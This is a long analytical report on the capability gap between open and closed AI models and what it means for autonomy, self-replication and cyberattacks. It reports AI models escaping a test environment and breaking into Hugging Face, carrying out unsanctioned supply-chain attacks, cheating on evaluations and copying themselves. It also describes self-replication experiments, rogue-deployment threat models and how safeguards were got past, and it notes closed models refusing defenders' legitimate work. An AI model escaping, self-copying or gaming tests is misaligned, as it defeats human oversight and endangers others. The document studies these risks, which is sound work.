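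s′ + c = 2 × (s + c), so s′ ÷ s = 2 + c ÷ s

If methods and compute used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute, so tripling output with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, she puts the figure at four to nine times. She then raises it to roughly tenfold because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but self-reports of productivity are not very reliable, so the agreement is only weak evidence for her estimate.

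Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the company probably increased its experimental compute as well. In the formula he uses,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A lab that adds only labour needs about 3.5 times as much to double its progress. If its research compute also doubles, it needs only twice the labour. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for this. The objection matters for predicting how fast the loop will run, but much less for the gap between rich and poor labs. Moonshot has neither Anthropic's internal models nor its research budget, so it is at a disadvantage whichever of the two explains more of the acceleration.

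The loop may also slow down because compute could become the limit once AI provides so much research labour that there are too few chips to test the resulting ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a lack of compute already makes extra research labour almost useless.

If the frontier speeds up, the measured lag in months grows much less than the distance in capability. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and in May 2026 the best open model was 8 points behind, a lag of about 7 months. Suppose the frontier now rises by 28 points a year and open models continue at 14. After a year, the distance would nearly triple to 22 points, but the lag would grow only to 9.4 months, because the faster frontier would have passed the open models' level fairly recently. Open models would need another 19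 months to reach the level the frontier had attained by then.

### Do open models give outsiders the same boost?

That example assumes that open developers don't speed up at all, which is too pessimistic. A university group can use Kimi K3 to write its research code, and a Chinese lab can use the best American model it can access. The three American agencies report that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software work. Outsiders therefore benefit somewhat from closed models as well as open ones.

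There seems to be no study like METR's of Moonshot, Z.ai or any other open developer, so the size of their gain is unknown. Tadepalli's formula suggests that if AI multiplies research labour by the same factor everywhere, every lab's progress speeds up in proportion and the richer lab gets no relative advantage. The richer lab pulls ahead if its internal model is a better researcher, if it can run many more copies, or if it also buys more chips for experiments. The richest labs probably have all of these advantages now. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies apply about 10,000 times as much compute to their models as ordinary users do.

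A small group is much better off with a downloaded model than with no assistant, and the model may be enough for work that needs little compute, such as improving a program or analysing existing data. But the group still needs chips to find out whether a new training method works at scale.

### Models that outsiders never see

A lab that keeps its strongest model to itself makes it harder for rivals to catch up by any route. They can't collect the model's answers, study its behaviour or even be sure that a new ability is possible. Meanwhile, the lab can use the model to do research and produce training data for its next one.

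Keeping models internal also makes the gap look smaller than it is. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos Preview rather than a lasting acceleration. The case for a faster trend depends on the internal models that METR included. In a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found it plausible that the company's models had passed its early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research by mid-July, months before outsiders could examine the evidence.

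There is little evidence on how long labs hold models back. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic put the closely related Fable 5 on general sale. In dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum user estimates from METR's chart that two internal models are only about three weeks of progress ahead of public models from the same dates. That is an amateur reading of a chart with most of the underlying data removed, and other internal models may be further ahead.

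These figures don't establish whether delays are getting longer, but we can use them to roughly correct the public lag, which was 93 days at the beginning of December. If the matching closed model had existed inside its lab for three weeks before release, the true lag was about 114 days. If it had existed for 114 days before release, the true lag was about 207 days, or almost seven months.

Companies also have a strong reason not to delay a release too long, because an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. Interconnects doubted in February that any leading lab would soon stop selling API access to its models. But a lab might withhold a model if using it internally would make a great deal of money or allow much faster progress.

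### Who pays for open models?

The developer of an open model pays for the chips, staff and data, then lets competitors sell the result. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert therefore argues that economics determines the supply of open models, however many people want them. Some developers release open models in the hope of attracting customers to their own hosted service or attention from investors. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and sells the chips people need to run them. Governments can also fund open models, and Lambert expects wealthy countries to see them as the only practical way to start a national AI programme.

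This is a weak foundation for companies that must fund larger training runs every year. The same article predicted that Chinese open developers would start having trouble raising money as early as late 2026, and that the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. If so, most of the evidence will come in 2027.

Closed labs have another source of income, their users, who also help improve the models. Millions of people give these labs difficult tasks from real jobs, and the labs may be able to use the results for reinforcement learning. Developers of open models learn much less from customers who run the models on their own machines. Interconnects describes this as the first technical area where closed labs could clearly pull ahead.

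Developers often change their minds about openness. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models, but in 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark models without weights, saying it might eventually offer open versions. Alibaba has kept many of its best models closed since 2024 while publishing smaller ones, but in July 2026 it promised that its next large model would be open. Baidu moved towards openness in 2025 with ERNIE 4.5 and gave DeepSeek's success as a reason.

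*Open weights are quietly closing up*, a blog post, describes a general trend towards tighter licences, with DeepSeek as an exception. Moonshot, for example, requires very large commercial users of Kimi K2.6 to display the model's name, which is a minor restriction compared with withholding the weights.

In the United States, Google's Gemma 4, the Nemotron models and the work of the start-up Arcee have added to the supply of open models, and Amazon published Ergo in December 2026. But American developers could not yet replace the Chinese ones at the top. If Chinese developers had published nothing in the past year, Ergo would have been the leading candidate for best open model, and the lag in early December would have been about six months instead of three. The loss would probably be larger, since American developers also learn from Chinese models. So if the Chinese government ended open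 releases, the lag could double without any change in technology.

### Which way the forces push

| Force | Effect on the gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying methods | Narrows it | Strong: labs have repeatedly reproduced breakthroughs within months |
| Distillation | Narrows it | Strong that it happens, moderate that it saves several-fold compute |
| Larger budgets of closed labs | Widens it | Strong on spending, but the lag has grown little so far |
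| AI-accelerated research | Widens it if the leaders gain more | Moderate for Anthropic, very thin for open developers |
| Withholding the strongest models | Widens and hides it | Weak: a few cases and one assumed date |
| Training on users' real tasks | Widens it | Weak: mostly a forecast |
| Decisions to publish weights | Either way | Strong that developers change course, weak on what they will do next |

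The forces that narrow the gap have been observed for longer than those that widen it, and they have kept open models within months of the frontier despite a huge difference in spending. The best reason to expect a wider gap is AI-accelerated research, whose effect has only recently become large enough to measure. Ho thinks chip shortages make Chinese labs unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the period after that. If faster research at the leading labs does outweigh copying and distillation, the gap in index points should start to grow well before the lag in months looks alarming.

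## How far can open models act on their own?

An open model can already work alone for hours, and it can run where no provider can monitor it or switch it off. It is much less certain whether one could be *self-sustaining*, meaning that it could obtain money and computing power and copy itself with no human operator. People call all three abilities "autonomy", although a model can have one without the others. The best closed models lead on long tasks, for example, but even a small open model on a private machine is outside any provider's control.

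### How long a task can they finish?

METR's time horizons measure how difficult a task an AI agent can complete, not how long it can keep working. An agent's horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, because different people or copies of an agent could solve them in parallel. So the fact that Kimi K3 spent 48 hours designing a chip does not mean it has a 48-hour horizon.

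Direct comparisons with open models are old. METR measured Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and a commenter in the forum discussion *how far behind are open models* gives its time horizon as 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed model released the same month as Kimi K2 Thinking, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. The closed model could therefore handle tasks about 2.8 times as long, though given METR's range the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.

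In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer. Every model it added to the chart from then until May was closed, so newer open models such as Kimi K3 have no comparable figure. A rough estimate is still possible. If horizons double every d months and open models lag by m months, the frontier's horizon is

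2^(m ÷ d)

times as long. The doubling time is now roughly four months, according to METR data that Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, cite. A lag of three months then means tasks 1.7 times as long at the frontier, and a lag of seven months means 3.4 times.

Frontier models have become hard to measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026) reports that METR also found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any model it had tested before. Reviewers check suspicious runs by hand and correct the scores, but the more a model cheats, the more its score depends on their judgment.

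The forum user louismegatron calculates from METR's older data that Chinese open models match the closed models of their day if they get two attempts at each task, and still cost less. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but METR's results contradict this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, its overall success rate is 50% with one attempt and 58% with two, compared with 75% if the two attempts were independent. More attempts could not raise the rate above 67%.

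METR's tasks are also scored automatically, whereas an agent working alone on a real job often has no such check and needs to be right the first time. Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon falls from 58 minutes to 15 if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

### Who can switch the model off?

A closed model's provider can cut off an agent at any moment, so an agent that could do a full day's work may stop after a minute. A weaker open model on the operator's own server is more autonomous in this sense, because an agent that uses it carries on until it finishes, gets stuck or the operator stops it.

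Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working language model there. Claude Opus 4.6 took control of the server in 97% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and it left a working model behind in 81%. Opus has no access to its own weights, which Anthropic keeps, so it installed an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, which could then run without either company.

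Trained refusals don't distinguish open from closed models very well. In the first stage of the experiment, Air and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 56% and Opus 4.6 in 10%. The prompts differed somewhat between models, so these rates are only loosely comparable. The provider's power to cut off an agent that did not refuse matters more than trained refusals.

An open model on rented hardware is less independent because the server's owner can still cut it off. Even a model that runs without a provider depends on people, since a model on a laptop stops when its owner shuts the lid. Running without a provider also doesn't make a model more skilled. GLM-5.2 would have stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated network on any hardware.

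### What a self-sustaining agent would need

METR set out the requirements in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent would have to

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn the money into computing power;
- make working copies of itself;
- adapt when something unexpected gets in the way.

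In 2024 METR developed this into a "rogue replication" threat model of agents that gather resources and avoid being shut down. METR's 2023 definition does not require the agent to steal its own weights, because they may already be available, as an open model's always are. To run outside its developer's servers, a closed model would first have to get its weights out and then find machines large enough to run them.

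AISI turned the idea into a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. It covers 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing a model on new machines, and keeping it running. The best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. But RepliBench scores each skill separately, and an agent that can do each step individually may still fail to complete them in sequence.

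Other early evidence was mixed. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which an agent moved a full set of weights to another machine. An open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time, but the researchers had given it access to the target. *SOCK* (2025) found that open and closed models had serious trouble both remembering what they had been doing and coordinating several agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies it assessed on the question had conflicting results. It also notes that tests can establish only so much, since no responsible researcher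 would release a self-copying agent on the internet to see how it fares.

A model that can copy itself won't necessarily do so unprompted. The success rate AISI measured on self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no spontaneous attempts, according to Air and colleagues. They also cite a study in which over half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when their work was under pressure and they controlled a cluster of servers. Whether a model would spread unprompted matters less if the model is open, because a person can tell it to.

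### Copying has become the easier part

In the 2026 experiment, four open models had to break into a server and then install their own weights and software on it. The two closed models in the table had to install Qwen3.5-122B. The rates leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Hardware running the agent | Runs | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | one A100 | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | one A100 | 31 | 13% |
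| Qwen3.5-122B | two H100s | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100 | 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's servers | 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's servers | 36 | 81% |

With so few runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B, measured at 33%, could be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. The trend is clearer than any single figure. Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, scored 6%, and Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model rose from zero to 13% in one generation. The A100 is an older data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and Qwen3.6-27B is also small enough to run on a top gaming card.

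The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, with a single prompt. In 2 hours and 41 minutes it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next target without human help. This single completed chain proves that such spread is possible, but not how often it would happen. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rates at the first, second and third server were 19%, 9% and 6%. If every copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would succeed at all three servers.

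These servers were also much easier targets than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and no active defences, and stored login details where the agent could find them. The agent knew which server to attack, and every server had chips capable of running the model. Few machines on the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

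The number of suitable targets matters because a population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one lasting copy before someone shuts it down. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time must find about 17 suitable servers to replace itself, and one that succeeds 33% of the time needs three. Speed would help the agent, since a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes and companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 security report that Air and colleagues cite. But moving 119 gigabytes of weights and running a model on someone else's chips leaves plenty of signs for a defender who is looking.

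None of this required the agents to support themselves financially. Copying takes an hour or less, while staying in business means finding customers, handling payments and recovering from mistakes for months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the time horizon needed for autonomous replication at weeks, and a commenter in the forum discussion *algorithmic perfection* attributes a figure of at least 40 hours to METR. METR's current tasks can't confirm whether any model has got that far. Running a business is also very messy, and METR finds that agents do worse on messy tasks than on its tidy software problems.

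In November 2025 METR judged that incremental improvements on GPT-5, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, were unlikely to create a risk of rogue replication. Open models have since reached the level of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, a later model. METR's judgement is therefore of little use for assessing this risk in the open models of late 2026.

### What would 10,000 servers cost?

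Suppose that open agents occupied 10,000 servers with eight H100 chips each. They would have 80,000 chips, or 4.6% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported. At the transaction price, the yearly rent is

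80,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.74 ≈ $1.92 billion

and at the advertised price it is about $2.47 billion. The lower figure is still about three times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on compute in 2025, at a yearly rate. Buying is no cheaper at first. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives an asking price of about $324,000 for a new eight-chip H100 server, so 10,000 of them would cost $3.2 billion before electricity.

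An eight-H100 server would have to earn $526 a day to cover its rent. By the estimate used earlier for a research institute, 80,000 H100-equivalents could run roughly 128,000 agents on Kimi K2.6, so each agent's share of the rent would be about $41 a day. The real cost would be higher, since Kimi K2.6 takes up most of the server's memory and leaves little room for long tasks. A single A100 running Qwen3.6-27B costs $24 to $48 a day.

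A human freelancer can easily earn $41 a day, but the agent would compete with anyone who rents the same chips, runs the same free weights and sells the same work openly. These competitors could also use a better closed model. This competition should push the price of the work down towards the cost of the compute, leaving little profit for an agent that has no legal identity or reputation. Cryptocurrency wouldn't bring in customers, but it could solve part of the payment problem. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services.

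Whether the population grows depends on its profits and its losses. Let e be the monthly earnings per dollar of rent, all of it spent on more rent, and s the share of servers that owners or authorities shut down each month. Starting from N₀ servers, the number after t months is

N(t) = N₀ × [e × (1 − s)]^t

If every dollar of rent earns $1.50 and nobody shuts any servers down, ten servers become 10,000 in about 17 months. If defenders remove a fifth of the servers every month, it takes just over three years. If they remove a third, the number of servers never grows. If every dollar of rent earns only $1.10, reaching 10,000 takes six years even with no losses, and losing one server in ten each month makes the number shrink.

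The formula favors large populations too much, because as they grow they have to find more customers and outbid more companies for chips. H100s without a long contract were sold out from February to April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and contracts of three months or more typically required a quarter of the payment in advance. For a year's rent on 80,000 chips, the advance payment would be about $480 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to rising demand for both closed and open models, and reports that H100 rents had gone up by 40%.

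Crime would avoid some of these limits. An agent that steals money doesn't need to offer competitive prices, and one that runs on hijacked servers pays no rent. But victims complain, owners want their chips back, and an agent that relies on hijacked servers soon faces the shortage of targets. A person or state could also pay the agents' bills. The agents would then not need to break even, but they would no longer be self-sustaining.

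A population of agents running on 10,000 servers therefore looks a long way off on present evidence. A hundred servers would cost only $19 million a year and could be much harder to find. METR's 2023 paper warns that copies could use spare money to fine-tune themselves or even train successors. A hundred servers would be plenty for fine-tuning but far too few to train a frontier model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that the copies best at earning money and avoiding detection would gradually replace the rest. Exact copies of the same weights don't differ enough for this selection to happen, so the agents would first have to change their instructions, software or weights.

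### Closed systems can act without permission too

A misbehaving agent inside a large AI company would already be running on the company's chips, so it would not have to earn or steal its first one. In a *rogue deployment*, copies of a model run on the company's machines without the company's knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment that took 1% of OpenAI's 2025 fleet would have 17,400 H100-equivalents, as many as in about 2,200 of the servers in the example. Renting that many would cost $418 million a year, but the agents would be using them at OpenAI's expense. The agents could also be using a stronger model than any that an open population can download.

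METR examined this possibility in a report published in May 2026. On METR's hardest tasks, agents routinely tried to cheat, "often in flagrant and elaborate ways", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. 80,000 Hours attributes this behavior to training, which rewards models for doing whatever convinces people that they have solved a problem. More compute would often help with that, so an agent could seek it without any long-term plan to escape.

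Others besides METR have reported such behaviour. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI has also reported on an agent that acted without permission during one of AISI's routine hacking tests. *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* recounts an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

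These models had more skill and far more computing power behind them than any open agent in the copying experiments. They also ran on machines whose owners could inspect the records and cut the power. That advantage holds only if the owners notice in time and the agents haven't already copied anything useful elsewhere. If a self-sustaining open agent spreads, an owner who finds it on one server could shut down only that copy.

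## Does the imbalance make attacks by small groups more dangerous?

An open model can do harm without earning money or copying itself, because a person can pay for the server and choose the target. Some attacks require only one copy of a sufficiently skilled model, so for these it hardly matters that a few companies own far more chips. The best protection is to fix weaknesses before open models become skilled enough to exploit them, but so far defenders have found weaknesses much faster than they have fixed them. When an attack requires a lot of computing for every victim, however, a shortage of chips still limits how many people a small group can reach.

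### Finding, fixing and installing

The *preparation window* is the time defenders have between a capability's appearance in closed models and its arrival in open ones. AISI describes the lag in hacking skill in this way, as time for defenders who can already use the best closed models. For each flaw in a program, somebody has to find it, write a fix and install the fix on every affected machine. If these steps take F, B and I days and the window lasts W days, the defenders finish in time only if

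F + B + I ≤ W

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were a little over five months apart, which gives a W of about 160 days. Someone who finds a flaw customarily waits up to 90 days before publishing it, so that the developer can write a fix. If the finder reports a flaw on the first day of the window and the developer takes the full 90 days, users have about 70 days left to install the fix.

Z.ai lengthened the window slightly by at first letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It published the weights after two weeks of testing with those partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

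### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to use the window is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. The company gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software instead of selling the model to the public. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

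Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. The project's first update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand they considered serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and the developers' better techniques for steering models and filtering out false alarms.

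Anthropic separately used its models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic (2026) published these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

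Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The share of real flaws fixed is probably higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some may be false alarms. But maintainers are short of people, and in May some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Companies that repair their own code move faster, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

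Some security experts distrust the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws when its detailed list contained 202. If Claude exaggerates severity, the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, but someone still has to search it for the dangerous flaws.

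Coverage was also limited. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, for a total of roughly 200, but estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. In October, Anthropic moved to three tiers of access for which security professionals can apply. Each new partner is also another place from which access can leak. Just Security reports that at least one group had gained access to Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

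Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainer releases the repair, so these totals don't measure how many machines are safe. The blogger jyn considers installation the hardest step and points out that a repaired version of Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. Engineers may have to visit such systems in person, or update them in stages so that the power stays on.

### Attackers can learn from a fix

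Publishing a fix starts a second, much shorter race between attackers and users. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the developer repaired, which used to take experts weeks, and then attack people who have not yet updated.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do. They used 18 fixes to a component of Firefox, which had taken a median of 19 days to get from Mozilla's public code to users. Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of them, the first in just under an hour. It also built eight attacks from 21 Windows fixes, for about $2,000 each. The slowest step had shrunk from weeks to hours, although the Firefox tests used the component on its own, and a real attacker would still have to reach victims and avoid detection.

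In June only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, but by October an open model could do similar work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet shipped into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox is a favourable case for defenders because it downloads its own updates, and Mozilla now ships small releases roughly weekly instead of monthly. Fixes take far longer to reach many medical devices and industrial machines.

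Every fix from projects like Glasswing protects the people who install it, but attackers can also study it. If defenders produce ten times as many fixes, an organisation that updates once a year is exposed to more attacks than before, at least until it updates.

### One copy or thousands

A *threshold harm* becomes possible as soon as a model is skilled enough, even if only one copy is running. Other harms grow with compute, because the attacker has to repeat the work for each target. For attacks with AI, the computing bill for n targets is roughly

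cost = k + n × c

where k is the cost of preparing the attack and c is the extra cost per target. For the Firefox attacks, k was about $1,000 and c is close to zero, since the same attack works on anyone with the same outdated version. Now suppose that an attacker wants to break into 10,000 companies with different networks. One long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so a single attempt on each company would cost $460,000. With DeepSeek V4-Pro it would cost about $12,000, although that model got less far. Most attempts would fail, and the attacker would also have to deal with whatever the successful ones produced.

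A small group can afford the Firefox attack as easily as a large company can, so a compute lead protects people from threshold harms only indirectly. The lead tends to give closed developers a capability first, which opens the preparation window, and it lets defenders search more code for flaws. Neither advantage protects computers that haven't been updated.

The compute gap protects better against the 10,000 tailored attacks. A group without money has to choose its victims, a hosting company may notice the traffic, and defenders can run more models to watch many networks at once. This protection weakens as running models gets cheaper.

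*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which a young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was not an expert criminal, since investigators found his full name and CV on a server he was using for the attacks. He often gave only vague instructions, and the models supplied the skills he lacked. Both models were closed, but he told them he had permission, and they flagged his requests only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren concludes that keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on better security. The case supports this conclusion for ordinary hacking, but it is weaker support for giving up on controlling much stronger models, which might make possible attacks that nobody can carry out with Opus 4.5.

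### Does more effort favour attack or defence?

If attackers and defenders both get better tools, which side gains depends on how good the tools already are. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examined simple models of ground invasions and software attacks. In both, increased investment by the two sides helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender once it was high.

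A small calculation shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker finds each with probability a, the defender finds and closes each with probability d, and the attacker needs one flaw that is still open. The chance of a successful attack is then

1 − [1 − a × (1 − d)]^10

When the attacker and defender have equally good tools, a = d. If each finds 1% of the flaws, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time, because it rarely finds a flaw to use. If each finds half, the attacker succeeds 94% of the time. If each finds 99%, the attacker's success rate falls back to 9%, because the defender has fixed almost all the flaws the attacker could find.

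This is the best argument for optimism about AI and hacking, and Anthropic hopes for the same outcome, which it calls a "permanent advantage for defenders". But the calculation assumes that defenders close every flaw they find. If both sides find 99% of the flaws and owners install only half of the fixes, the attacker succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. In that case, better search tools make things worse. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that defenders can't keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automating their work.

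Defence may never win against some threats. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good for humanity or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could have made from common materials. Cities would probably not have survived, because among millions of people a few would always be willing to use it.

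The arithmetic behind this worry is simple. If n groups each have an independent chance p of using a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the yearly chance that any one capable group attacks, is one in 100,000, the yearly risk of at least one attack is 0.01% with ten such groups and 63% with a hundred thousand. The risk rises as more groups become able to act, even if none becomes more malicious.

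Bostrom argues that a world with a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, could survive only with far more effective policing, including close surveillance, and stronger global government. Those powers would themselves be dangerous if the wrong people controlled them. His argument doesn't show that an open AI model is or will become a black ball. Even with a skilled model, an attacker may also need materials, equipment and practice. Still, his argument is a reason to take seriously a small probability of a model that is a black ball, even if nearly all of its users are harmless.

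### The dispute of July 2026

These questions became a public dispute in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and a few days later it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

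Much of the dispute was about a ban on open models, which Amodei did not propose and said Anthropic had never advocated. He called harmless open models "a public good" and argued that banning American businesses from using open models would be pointless as a safety measure, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can recall them after release.

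The signatories assume that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Anthropic acts on the same assumption when it gives Mythos to selected defenders. They disagree about whether giving such models only to selected defenders is enough. An incident that month supported the signatories' position. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then used its own copy of GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. One incident can't show how often this happens, but having to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack is a serious problem for a defender.

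They then argue that open models strengthen defence because many teams can find and repair flaws. Amodei replies that the opposite seems at least as likely. His main worry is biology, where a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Defence would take years even in the best case, he argues, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

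The comparison with open-source software fails here because a developer can copy a software fix to a million machines at almost no cost, while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. If that takes two years and the preparation window lasts six months, early access to the model doesn't give defenders enough time, unless they have already prepared against a wide range of diseases. But Amodei presents the biological danger as a worry, not a measured risk, and he wants tests before release to settle the question. The letter doesn't discuss biology, which is a large gap in an argument about safety.

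The signatories also expect openness to produce better safeguards, since outsiders can examine the model and improve its protections. Amodei doubts that this necessarily follows, although he points to promising research on making open models safer. Outsiders can discover more about a model if they have its weights, but their improvements don't change the copies that attackers already have.

Finally, they point out that closed models fail too, and the evidence supports them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general methods for getting past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the hacker in Addis Ababa got past safeguards just by falsely claiming to have permission. Developers of closed models can at least repair such faults afterwards.

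Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and many of the smaller signatories build products on open models. OpenAI and Google also signed, although most of their AI income comes from closed models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones limit what it can charge. Amodei rejected the accusation that he wanted to protect his business and pointed out that he opposed the ban that would have done so. Still, he asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

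### What GLM-5.2 refuses to do

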